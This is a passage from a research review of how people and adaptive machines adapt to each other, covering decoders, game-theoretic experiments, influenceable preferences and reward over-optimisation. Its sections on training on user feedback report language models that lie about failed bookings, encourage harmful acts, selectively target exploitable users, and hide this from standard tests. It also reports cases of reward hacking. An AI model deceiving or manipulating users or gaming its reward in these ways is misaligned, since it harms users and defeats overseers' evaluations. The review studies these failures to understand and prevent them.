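Madduri also raises a simpler explanation. Muscle signals fluctuate at random, and a decoder that moves three quarters of the way towards the best fit for the last 20 seconds will follow many of these fluctuations, while a slower decoder averages them out. This would make fast updates worse even if the user learned nothing, so the result is stronger evidence for slow decoders than for the theory of matched learning rates. Madduri compared two decoder settings without knowing the users' learning rates. A direct test of the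 theory would have to measure each user's rate and vary the decoder's around it. Many of the best decoders for implanted electrodes adapt quickly, and Madduri suggests that their experienced users may learn at a different speed from beginners.

The penalty provides a more specific test, because the game predicts that the user will work harder when the decoder does less. When both penalties are small, multiplying b by 10 should increase E and reduce D by a factor of about 1.8 each, with almost no change in accuracy. In the experiment, both E and D changed in the predicted direction. The penalty had no effect on tracking, but this is weaker evidence because Madduri had used pilot tests to choose penalties that would not affect tracking.

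The size of the changes did not fit the model as well. Participants made up for only part of the decoder's change, so the dot moved faster with the low penalty than with the high one. With the low penalty, some participants reduced their effort and kept a similar speed, some maintained their effort and went faster, and others did a bit of both. Madduri sorted them into these groups by eye and suggests that the differences reflect personal preferences. Neither cost function includes speed, so the model cannot predict which of these a participant will do.

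Madduri found only slight differences between the final encoder-decoder pairs when the decoders started with different weights. Because the model has two mirror-image equilibria, a decoder that started with negative weights could have led people to reverse their muscle movements. They did not, presumably because they already had habits.

The effect on effort could have practical uses. Burden, one of the study's senior researchers, told Gillam that a rehabilitation interface could elicit muscle activity that is hard to produce on command. In other applications, a lower penalty could reduce the user's muscle effort.

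### What the estimates can show about the user

Waggoner accepts that changing the decoder changed how the whole system behaved, but argues that the encoder estimates do not isolate the user's part in it. The proof compares two systems that produce exactly the same series of encoder estimates. In one, the user follows a fixed rule throughout. In the other, the user's rule keeps changing, but the changes cancel out in the regression within each stretch of data.

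In a one-dimensional example, two users each see the dot miss by 1 centimetre twice within a 20-second stretch. The user with the fixed rule responds with a signal of 1 both times, and the other responds with 1.2 and then 0.8. The regression fits a single multiplier to the whole stretch, so it gives 1 for both users.

Waggoner also warns of the opposite mistake, in which the estimate changes although the user has not. As the decoder improves, the user sees smaller misses, and people may respond differently to small misses than to large ones. Suppose the user's signal is always the square root of the miss. When the miss shrinks from 4 to 1, the signal falls from 2 to 1, so the estimated multiplier doubles from 0.5 to 1 even though the user's rule has not changed.

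The two-system proof does not cover this second case. The regression would recover the user's rule under any decoder if the rule were linear and any noise in the signal were unrelated to what was happening on the screen. But there is no reason to expect a person learning a new skill to follow an exactly linear rule, and in a closed loop the noise in one moment's signal affects where the dot is in the next.

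The objection therefore applies most strongly to explanations of the user's behaviour. A user who minimises effort, as the game assumes, might work harder when the decoder is weak, but so might a user who has learned nothing and strains disproportionately as the dot falls further behind. Waggoner concludes that claims about predicting or shaping behaviour should be about the joint system, not the user alone.

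One of Madduri's findings does not depend on the encoder estimates. Participants' tracking error at the middle and end of trials was lower in the second half of the session than in the first. Both halves contained the same eight decoder conditions, and the decoder started from random weights every time, so the improvement must have come from the participants. This is good evidence that they learned, but it does not show what rule they learned by.

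To identify that rule, Waggoner proposes adding small random changes to the decoder. Normally the user's own actions affect which misses the user sees next, because they move the dot and determine how the decoder adapts. If a random change makes the dot move too far, the next muscle signal is a response to a miss that the user did not cause. After enough of these changes, an experimenter could compare responses to similar misses early and late in training to see whether the user's rule had changed.

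Another proposal is to fit a suitably restricted model with an explicit hidden state for the user's learning. A further proposal is to run longer experiments in which the decoder is reset less often, which could help separate a temporary reaction to a new decoder from a lasting change.

### Attributing gains in speech interfaces

Interfaces that turn brain activity into speech or text usually include a language model, which replaces improbable sequences of sounds or letters with probable ones. *From Neurons to Conversation*, the review of these systems, warns that co-adaptation makes it difficult to tell whether a gain came from better neural control, updates to the decoder or a stronger language model.

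The contribution of the language model is the easiest to measure, because researchers can switch it off.

One system that the review covers decoded attempted handwriting. Its decoder identified 94.1% of characters correctly by itself and more than 99% with a language model. But a language model can also hide a failure of control. It may turn a weak signal into a fluent sentence that the user did not intend, and a good accuracy score on predictable text will not reveal this.

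The user's contribution is harder to separate from the decoder's. Users may change their timing, exaggerate whatever the decoder picks up best, or switch from attempting to speak to imagining the sounds. Some of these strategies improve control without resembling ordinary speech, and a decoder that keeps updating will adapt to them. The review also describes the risk that user and decoder continually "chase" each other, and recommends cautious updates that account for the decoder's uncertainty. It also recommends that researchers publish learning curves and changes within sessions, and distinguish improvements driven by the user from those driven by the model.

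### Adapting without a known target

Madduri's decoder could adapt because the software had the target's position. *Guiding functional reorganization of motor redundancy using a body-machine interface* notes that such adaptation may not be feasible when nobody can reasonably estimate what the user intends. In preference learning, such an estimate is usually unavailable.

Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, trained an interface without a target, a reward signal or any feedback from the user about its performance. They assumed that people give less erratic commands when an interface is intuitive. Someone typing on a keyboard with scrambled keys hesitates and tries one key after another, even though every letter is still available. The algorithm therefore looks for the interface with the highest mutual information between the user's commands and what happens next:

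score = H(command) − H(command | change in the system)

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term is high if the user gives a wide variety of commands, and the second is low if each change in the system goes with a particular command. If a user gives four commands equally often and each has its own recognisable effect, the score is 2 bits. If a confused user picks at random between two commands for each effect, the score falls to 1 bit. A user who has given up and always sends the same command scores 0, so the algorithm can't raise the score by frustrating users until they give up.

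Reddy and colleagues first calculated the score for existing recordings of people typing with their eyes, controlling a simulated robot arm and playing a video game. Higher scores tended to go with better performance, with an average rank correlation of 0.43. The correlation was initially negative in one set of recordings, in which software helped players land a spacecraft by overriding commands that would have made it crash. This reduced the players' influence over the next moment but increased it over the rest of the game. The correlation became positive when the researchers measured the effect of commands at the end of each game. Choosing the right time to measure the effect therefore requires some knowledge of what users want to control, even though the method is meant to work without knowing their task.

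In a further experiment, 12 people moved a cursor with a mouse whose direction the software had rotated by an unknown angle. They tried each angle for ten short rounds, then the algorithm calculated the score and chose another angle. Within 30 minutes, it found angles at which people got much closer to the targets than with random ones. The comparison somewhat favours the algorithm, because ten rounds may be too few to learn a random angle.

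The algorithm usually settled near either no rotation or a rotation of 180 degrees, which moves the cursor in exactly the opposite direction to the mouse. People find a complete reversal easy to understand, and once they have adjusted to it, their commands are as informative as before. This resembles the mirror-image solution in Madduri's game. A score based only on information can be used to check that a person's signals have consistent effects, but the person has to make sure that they are the right effects. The mouse users could do this because they saw the cursor go the wrong way, but most annotators would get no such sign that they had to reverse their answers.

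## When one side leads and the other follows

In Madduri's game, the person and the decoder each had their own penalty on effort, but both gained when the dot moved closer to the target. Many adaptive systems have goals that overlap less with those of their users. For instance, a video service may be tuned to increase viewing time, while the viewer wants to watch something good and then stop. In such cases it matters which side can anticipate the other's response, as well as how fast each side adapts.

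### Four outcomes of one game

Suppose a shop sets a price and a customer decides how much to buy. If each choice is best given the other, they are in a Nash equilibrium, the kind of equilibrium in Madduri's game. If the shop sets its price first, knowing how much the customer will buy at each price, the shop is the leader in a Stackelberg game and the customer is the follower. The shop can also announce a rule instead of a price, such as 10% off orders above $50. This is a reverse Stackelberg game, called an inverse Stackelberg game in *Single-Stage Causal Incentive Design via Optimal Interventions*, in which the leader's strategy is a mapping from the follower's decisions to the leader's own.

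A Nash equilibrium can be worse for both sides than another available outcome. Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, turned the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game into movement tasks. Pairs of people mostly reached the Nash solution, but a single person playing both sides, one with each hand, found the cooperative solution.

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, designed a game in which these outcomes lie at different points, so that an experimenter can see which one people reach. The person moves a cursor left or right to choose a number h, and an algorithm chooses a number m. The costs are

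person's cost = ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

machine's cost = ½m² + h² − hm

The person sees a bar whose height represents their cost and is told to keep the bar as short as possible. The screen shows neither m nor the machine's cost.

For a given m, the person's cost is lowest at h = m/3 − 2/15. For a given h, the machine's cost is lowest at m = h. Both equations hold only at h = m = −0.2, which is the Nash equilibrium.

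If the machine always responds at once with m = h, the person is in effect the leader. Substituting h for m in the person's cost gives 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0.2.

The machine can lead by following a rule of the form m = Lh. The person's cost then becomes

(½ − L/3 + 7L²/30)h² + (2/15 − 22L/75)h + 12/125

The machine's cost is lowest when h and m are both 0, so its best rule makes 0 the person's best choice too. With L = 5/11 the middle term disappears and the person's cost is about 0.4h² + 0.096, so any movement away from 0 makes the bar taller.

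In the remaining outcome, a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, each side correctly predicts how the other will react to a small change and responds as well as possible given that prediction. This happens when the machine's rule is roughly m = 1.35h.

| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Person leads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
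| Consistent expectations | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine leads with a rule | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

### How the machine's method changed the outcome

Chasnov and colleagues ran three experiments, each with 20 people recruited online. In the first, the machine adjusted m by gradient descent on its own cost, at seven rates. At a rate of zero, the lowest, m stayed at −0.2 and people settled near the Nash equilibrium. At the highest rate, m copied h immediately and people settled near the outcome in which the person leads. This outcome favoured the person and, in theory, did not raise the machine's cost.

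People did not need to know they were leading. Suppose someone at the Nash equilibrium moves from −0.2 to −0.1. If m stays put, the person's cost rises from 0.144 to 0.149, so they go back. If m follows, the cost falls to 0.116, so they continue. Fast updates made tracking worse in Madduri's experiment, but here a fast machine was easy to use because its response was simple and always the same.

The machine's rate changed where people ended up, which would not have happened if they had followed the slope of their own cost with m held constant, as the user does in Madduri's model. They seem instead to have tried a movement and judged it by the height of the bar after the machine had reacted.

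Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, found the same shift in games with two-dimensional actions and 30 people per version. They then showed another 30 people a small map of the costs of positions near the cursor. This moved people's choices back towards the Nash equilibrium, which was worse for them. The map showed lower costs in that direction, but those costs were accurate only if the machine did not respond to the person's move.

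In the second experiment of Chasnov and colleagues, the machine estimated how people responded to it. In one trial it used the rule m = Lh, where m is its own action and h is the person's. In the next it added a small constant to the rule, then divided the change in h by the change in m. When L is 1, a person who responds optimally moves 0.2 to the left for every 1 that m moves to the right. The machine then calculated its best rule given this response, which is L = 1.17. It ran this procedure ten times.

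The machine's rules shifted significantly towards the rule for consistent expectations, but the shift in people's actions was not statistically significant. The change left people better off and the machine worse off. The machine's estimates of people's responses were roughly accurate, but each calculation treated the response as fixed, and people responded differently as soon as the rule changed.

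In the third experiment, the machine tried two slightly different values of L in successive trials, compared its own costs, and moved L in the direction that lowered them, without estimating people's responses. People's actions shifted from about 0.2 towards 0, the machine's optimum. By the last round, the machine's cost was not significantly different from the lowest possible value, though L had not quite reached 5/11. In theory, the person's cost rises by 20%, from 0.080 to 0.096.

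The people in this experiment made close to the best choices available given the machine's rule, and more careful adjustment would not have helped them. A person can adapt optimally and still serve the other side's objective. To notice the loss, the participants would have needed to know that the same machine could have followed a different rule. Whether the result counts as a loss also depends on the comparison, because a cost of 0.096 is worse than when the person leads but better than the 0.144 of the Nash equilibrium.

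Chasnov and colleagues repeated the third experiment with nine different optima for the machine, and people moved to those as well. The method also worked with cost functions of another shape. However, the participants had no reason to care about the height of the bar beyond following instructions, and they could not see what the machine was doing. Chasnov and colleagues note that someone who thought about the machine's policy, and not just the next movement, could reduce its advantage. None of the participants did, which is unsurprising because they had no information about the policy and only 20 seconds per trial.

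A good match between person and machine therefore does not show whose goal it serves. In the first experiment, at the highest rate, the machine made nearly all the adjustments and the person benefited. In the third, both sides adjusted, and the machine benefited because it chose the rule the person adapted to.

### A robot that decides when to teach

Leading can also help the person if both sides want the same thing. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) studies a person and a robot clearing a table together. Both score a point for every object that ends up in a bin. The robot's software contains the correct payoffs, but the person does not know that the robot may knock over a bin or that it cannot lift a full bottle.

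| Robot's action | Person only clears cups | Person also moves the bin | Person also moves the bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pick up the closest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Pick up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

At first the person only clears cups. In this model of partial adaptation, whenever the robot tries an action, the person has a 90% chance of learning the best response to it, but learns nothing about how to respond to its other actions. An earlier model by Nikolaidis and others assumed that people either adopt the robot's whole plan or keep their own.

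The robot has to decide whether a failure now is worth what the person will learn from it. Over two rounds, reaching for both bottles has an expected score of 0 + 3.6 = 3.6, which is less than the 4 the robot gets by doing nothing. Over three rounds, reaching for both bottles has an expected score of 0 + 3.6 + 3.96 = 7.56 and doing nothing scores 6, so the robot should fail on purpose in the first round.

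Nikolaidis and colleagues also prove that if the robot can tell what the person has learned, it should do its teaching first. Once the person knows the best response to one action, the robot should never give up that action to teach a more valuable one. If teaching the better action were worthwhile with few rounds left, it would have been even more worthwhile earlier, when more rounds remained.

A robot that assumes complete adaptation instead starts with the closest bottle, because that scores more than failing with both and, under its assumption, teaches the person just as much. It reaches for both bottles in the second round, but a person who has seen only the bin fall has no reason to empty the bottle. If people adapt partially, this plan scores an average of only 1 + 0 + 3.6 = 4.6.

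In an experiment with 60 people and three rounds, the robot that assumed partial adaptation led to scores 42% higher than the other robot when it could not observe what people had learned, and 52% higher when the experimenter asked people what they had learned after each round. The difference between the two models was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The gain was smaller than the calculation suggests, partly because some people who had not seen the robot fail emptied the bottle anyway, since they had time. People also learned more slowly than the model assumed. In the second round, 73% knew what to do, compared with the assumed 90%, but by the third everyone did.

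The participants came from a university campus and did a single task. The advantage of the more realistic model also shrinks in long simulations, where people eventually learn everything. The robot's behaviour was harmless because it changed what people knew about the payoffs without changing the payoffs themselves.

### When the judge can change

A system that learns from human approval may also be able to change the payoffs. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes this by extending the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which one reward function R scores every action. The paper adds a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person judges an outcome. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ.

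In their main example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob does not want to see them and rates the first exposure at −100. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later one at +100. The total is 0 after two steps and 100 after three, so a system that adds up Bob's ratings over three or more steps does best by converting him. As with the robot, later gains outweigh a loss at the start, but here the gains come from preferences that the system created.

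Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version. They consider a person with two possible reward functions and an action that permanently switches the person from the first to the second. If the best average reward after the switch is higher than the best average without it, a system that maximises ratings as they come in will make the switch, provided it plans far enough ahead. For example, a gain of 1 per step would make up for a one-off loss of 100 after 100 steps. The theorem applies however strongly the person objects at first, as long as the objection is finite.

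Making a system plan less far ahead rules out influence that takes a long time or pays off late, but it can encourage influence whose harms appear late. For example, clickbait gets a good response now but makes the user trust the recommendations less later, so only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this problem was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer planning horizons.

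Another option is to choose more carefully which of the person's preferences count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a problem with each. One of their test cases, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man named Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he isn't pursuing it. If an assistant encouraged him and he became one, he would hate it.

| Which preferences count | What can go wrong |
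|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Those the person has at the end | Bob's original objection counts for nothing, so converting him pays even in a single step |
| Those the person has at the start | The system resists later changes of mind, and pushes Derek into a life he will hate |
| Those the person would have had without the system | The system cannot help anyone develop better preferences, and still pushes Derek |
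| Those at each moment, with any influence on them forbidden | Often the system may only do nothing |
| Those at the present moment, ignoring the future | The system produces clickbait and is less capable |
| One set that somebody has judged to be correct | Somebody has to make that judgement, and the system may still lead the person away from those preferences |
| All those the person could come to have, none of which may do worse than without the system | Often the system may only do nothing |

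The last objective is their own proposal, and its appeal is that no version of the person has grounds to object. It would allow a tutor whose lessons the student welcomes both before and after taking them. But Bob's two versions disagree about everything, so the only acceptable system is one that does nothing.

The constructed cases show that no objective on the list is safe everywhere, but not how often these failures occur, and Carroll and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They also point out that the mathematics does not determine whether an influence is bad. If the −100 and +100 are a child's ratings of piano lessons, many parents would approve of the system that insists on the lessons. Influence is also defined by comparing the person with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing, which is hard to estimate for a service that someone uses every day. Carroll and colleagues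 remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory that settles such cases.

How far this applies to reward modelling depends on how feedback is collected. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF for language models to the second objective in the table, because annotators judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have affected them by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving something out. But an annotator who spends a few minutes on a pair of replies has little time to develop new preferences, so a reply is more likely to mislead them than to change what they want. Lasting change is a greater concern when a system talks to the same person for months and trains on that person's reactions.

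### What happens when a model trains on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied training on users' reactions. A language model held conversations with a second model, which played the user and gave a thumbs up or down, and the first model trained on the results. The researchers repeated this cycle several times. They used many simulated users and conversations of only one or two exchanges, so the experiments did not test influence that builds up over months. The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already had safety training and initially behaved well in nearly all conversations.

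Within a few cycles the model had learned to get approval by harmful means. In one setting, it tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and it learned to encourage them.

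Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users reward such encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving the others appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change.

Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better. It stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model steered users away from booking instead, which is harder to spot.

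In most of these cases, the model deceived or pleased the judge without changing the judge's preferences. In the setting closest to Bob's, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience in the short term and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to leave out the risks. However, Williams and colleagues describe this set-up as unrealistic, and they wrote the approval rules for all the simulated users. The experiments show that a model will learn through training to find and exploit such users if they exist, but they don't measure how many real people respond this way.

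Williams and colleagues cite Wen and others (2024) as evidence from real people. In that study, RLHF led models to mislead human annotators about whether answers were correct. Williams and colleagues add that paid annotators are harder to exploit in one respect, because the model usually has no information about the individual who will judge its answer and so can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

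### Limiting influence, and recognising it

More recent work proposes ways to limit influence. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats preferences as probabilities and suggests two limits on how far a system may move them, one for each step and one for the total:

change in one step ≤ δ_max, and sum of all changes ≤ B

Suppose a reader chooses long articles 60% of the time, δ_max is 2 percentage points and B is 10. The system could lower that share to 50% but no further, and this would take at least five steps. Bob's sudden conversion would break the per-step limit. The rule restricts good influence as much as bad, so it would also slow down a tutor. It is an untested proposal, and applying it requires knowing how much of a change the system caused.

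Preferences are difficult to infer because people's choices also change as they find out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) formalises the problem of inferring preferences from someone who is still discovering them, such as a viewer who does not yet know which films they enjoy. Such a person's early choices are a poor guide to what they want, and an algorithm should model their behaviour as improving over time.

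If a viewer picks thrillers half the time in the first month and 80% of the time in the third, they may have discovered an existing taste or acquired a new one from the recommendations. The model should give more weight to the later choices if the taste already existed, but doing so would reward the system for its own influence if the recommendations created it. The choices alone don't show which happened. A service could withhold personalised recommendations from a random group of viewers and compare how their choices develop with everyone else's. This would show the average effect of the recommendations, but not what happened to any particular viewer.

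## What a fixed reward model cannot supply

The simplest way to do reward modelling is to collect comparisons once, fit a reward model to them, and keep that model fixed while the system trains. This freezes the comparisons, which cover only the kinds of output the system was producing when they were collected. It also freezes the annotators' criteria, because nobody asks them again, and the interpretation of their answers, because the preference model and the reward estimates no longer change.

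A person using a fixed cursor decoder can learn to compensate for its errors. With a fixed reward model, the annotators have finished their work, so only the system in training is still learning. It learns whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour that the reward model overrates.

### When the system outgrows its labels

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a system adapts further and further to a frozen reward model. Asking people at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs of replies labelled by the gold model, then optimised replies for a small model's score and scored the results with the gold model too. Both scores rose at first, but later the gold score fell while the small model's score kept rising. This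 effect is known as reward over-optimisation.

To measure how far the system had moved, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new system's replies, of

log(probability of the reply now / probability of the reply at the start)

If a system stops giving the replies that made up half of its output and doubles the probability of the rest, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69. The distance d is the square root of the divergence, or 0.83.

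The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the system writes n replies and the software keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The divergence is then log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gain in gold reward, R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes how well optimisation pays at first, and β how strongly it backfires later. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n sampling gives:

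| Replies to choose from (n) | Distance d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 60,000 replies therefore gives a worse result than choosing from 10, although the reward model's own score is higher. One of the test questions was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 replies, according to a small reward model, was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a description of a tornado. (The best of 30,000 was about potholes, and the gold model scored it above the sponge, so the gold model was not a perfect judge either.)

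Gao and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is random error in the reward model, which means that some replies get selected only because chance error raised their scores. This makes the gains smaller than the reward model predicts but, if the errors are well behaved, does not turn them into losses. The second, which causes most of the decline, is selecting replies outside the range that the comparisons covered. For example, if longer answers were always better among the labelled replies, the reward model may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps.

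Later studies found the same curve in other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for methods that fit a language model directly to comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports it for rubrics, written lists of criteria that another model checks. In a medical test, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined, while the score used for training rose to 72%.

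But an imperfect reward model does not always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a model that adds the same constant to every true reward. Its scores are all wrong, but it still ranks the replies correctly, so optimising against it does no harm. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) examines which ranking errors matter most. If a reward model reverses the order of the best replies, results look acceptable at first and then collapse. If it ranks only the top 10% correctly and misjudges the rest, results soon come close to the best possible.

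The most recent evidence comes from Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026). In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, they trained a language model to act as a counsellor, using a reward model fitted to the preferences of clinical psychologists. The reward rose throughout the 200 training steps, but the score on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. The share of replies that began with "Okay" went from almost none to about 60%. In a second task, creative writing, nearly every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

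The gain from collecting more comparisons at the start grows slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that, in a simplified model, the largest achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to this, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only 40%. The paper's experiments over that range, with a large reward model in place of people, fit the formula well. They clearly rule out growth in proportion to the number of comparisons or its square root, but distinguish the formula less clearly from a plain logarithm. All the labelled replies came from the original system, so the result does not apply to labels that people add as the system changes.

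### Fresh labels and repairs

An obvious remedy is to label the system's new outputs and refit the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict the benefit. If the total distance is divided equally among k rounds of labelling and training, the final reward should rise by

β × d × log k

If βd is 1, a second round adds 0.69, a third 0.41 and a fourth 0.29. The prediction assumes that α and β stay constant across rounds and that the distances can be summed.

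Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF, each with simulated labels for replies to 1,000 instructions. Over-optimisation shrank but did not disappear, and the improvement levelled off after three rounds. After one round, a system that moved far enough from its starting point had a negative gold score, but after four rounds the score stayed positive even at large distances, provided that each round of training restarted from the original system.

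Pooling the labels from all four rounds worked best. But a reward model trained only on the newest labels also beat the first-round model, even though it had no more data, so the benefit comes partly from which outputs are labelled, not just how many. When each round continued from the previous system instead of restarting, later training often failed to undo earlier over-optimisation.

Four rounds take four times the labelling of one, and each round must wait for people to judge the new outputs. Some methods avoid this by updating the reward without people. *Cooper* (2025) trains the reward model and the language model together, and outperforms both a rule-based reward and a learned one used alone. The reward model's labels come from rules that check answers and from another language model, so it cannot pick up a change in what people want.

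Baldo and colleagues kept the reward model fixed and added penalties during training. Every five steps, a language model searched 32 recent replies for bad habits that the reward model seemed to reward, and added a description of at most one new habit to a list. A second language model checked every reply for the listed habits and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each one it found. The counselling score now peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80, so the method also did better than stopping the original training at its peak. The language model that wrote the descriptions also scored the main benchmark, which could have favoured the method, but another judge ranked the results in the same order.

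They also tried to correct the reward model itself by adding about 15,000 comparisons, constructed automatically from the replies that had triggered penalties, to the original 30,000 or so. The new reward model was no more accurate on test comparisons (78.6% against 78.5%), and training against it led to over-optimisation again, mostly through different habits. This shows that removing the known faults in a reward model can leave others that training then exploits. It does not show that repeated human labelling would fail, because they made only one correction and collected no new human labels.

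It is also possible to start from a reward function that somebody wrote by hand and use people's answers only to correct it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, give the example of a traffic simulation that rewards a high average speed. The self-driving cars learn to block a motorway on-ramp so that other vehicles cannot slow the traffic down by joining it. The repair method adds a learned correction g:

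repaired reward = original reward + g

In each round, a person compares the system's current behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. Suppose the original reward gives 10 points for blocking the ramp and 6 for driving normally, but the person prefers normal driving. The method favours taking points away from blocking over adding them to normal driving, because most exploits come from rewards that are too high somewhere. A correction of −5 leaves blocking with 5 points against 6 for normal driving, so the method predicts that the person will choose normal driving 73% of the time. The method also discourages changes where the original reward already matches the person's preference. Both of these biases weaken over time, in case the original reward has other faults.

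Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and a small grid world. After two corrections, it did better than every alternative in three of the four environments, and in traffic it matched a method that learned the whole reward from preferences. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative in all four. But in the insulin task, longer training against the repaired reward eventually made results worse, so some exploitable errors remained.

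The method needs fewer comparisons, but each one takes more work because the person has to judge a complete episode instead of a short clip. An insulin episode lasts 5,760 steps. The experiments simulated the answers using the same logistic link that the method assumes, so the method always interpreted them correctly. Like the gold models, the simulated judges all had the same fixed preferences.

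### When people revise their criteria

Real judges change their minds, sometimes within an hour. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of nine professionals who build products with language models. A language model had picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and described them. The participants had up to 40 minutes to write criteria for good output and grade examples with a thumbs up or down, while thinking aloud. Software then looked for automatic checks that agreed with their grades.

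Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants, for example, had required everything the model picked out to be a proper noun. After seeing how often it fell short, they wanted to accept outputs in which most were proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. The participants had to grade outputs to work out the criteria they needed for grading.

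One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. A reward model trained on these grades would have learned a standard the participant no longer held. If people instead change their grading partway through, the data mix two standards. For example, an annotator might pick reply A over reply B 27% of the time under the old standard and 73% of the time under the new one. If half of the labels come from each period, A wins 50% of the time and the fitted reward difference is 0, which is wrong for both standards.

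The study was small, most participants did the same task, and there was no comparison group, so it shows that drift happens but not how common it is or when it stops. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asked people for criteria before and after they saw outputs. Afterwards, they were more inclined to add criteria about formatting and readability. This second study raises the question of whether the added criteria reflect genuine drift or a reaction to the particular examples. One way to find out would be to show the same people outputs from a different system and see which new criteria they still apply.

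How a reward model should respond to a change in someone's judgement depends on why it changed. If they noticed a fault they had not thought of before, they have learned something that the reward model should learn too. But someone who accepts most of what they asked for because the system rarely delivers all of it may only have lowered their expectations. If so, the person has adapted to the system, and updating the reward model would make the lower standard permanent.

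The remedy is to let people see outputs before they settle on criteria, and to let them revise earlier grades. One participant in the study by Shankar and colleagues suggested that everyone should look at 20 examples first. Attune, a scoring tool described in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), derives its criteria from the outputs instead of having people state them in advance. The work of regrading grows with the amount of data. Someone who revises a criterion after 60 tweets can look at all 60 again, but few teams could review the 30,000 comparisons behind the counselling model again. Shankar and colleagues add that any change in the outputs may require people to grade again or rethink their criteria.

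### When one reward stands for people who disagree

Even if nobody's criteria change, different people may have different ones, and a single reward model has to give each reply one number. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are experts and half are beginners, and they value three explanations like this:

| Explanation | Reward for experts | Reward for beginners | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 4 | 0 | 2 |
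| Mixed | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Plain | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If both groups answer according to the standard link, the mixed explanation wins 55% of its comparisons with each of the others. The fitted reward puts it only 0.21 ahead, but a system that simply maximises the reward will give the mixed explanation to everyone. Each user then gets 2.5 when they could have had 4.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) relates reward modelling to the Borda count, a voting rule. Under certain conditions, a fitted reward ranks replies by how often they beat a randomly chosen alternative. This favours compromises that no group strongly dislikes over polarising replies. People may want a compromise in a public announcement that everyone will read, but it makes less sense for a chatbot that can answer each user differently.

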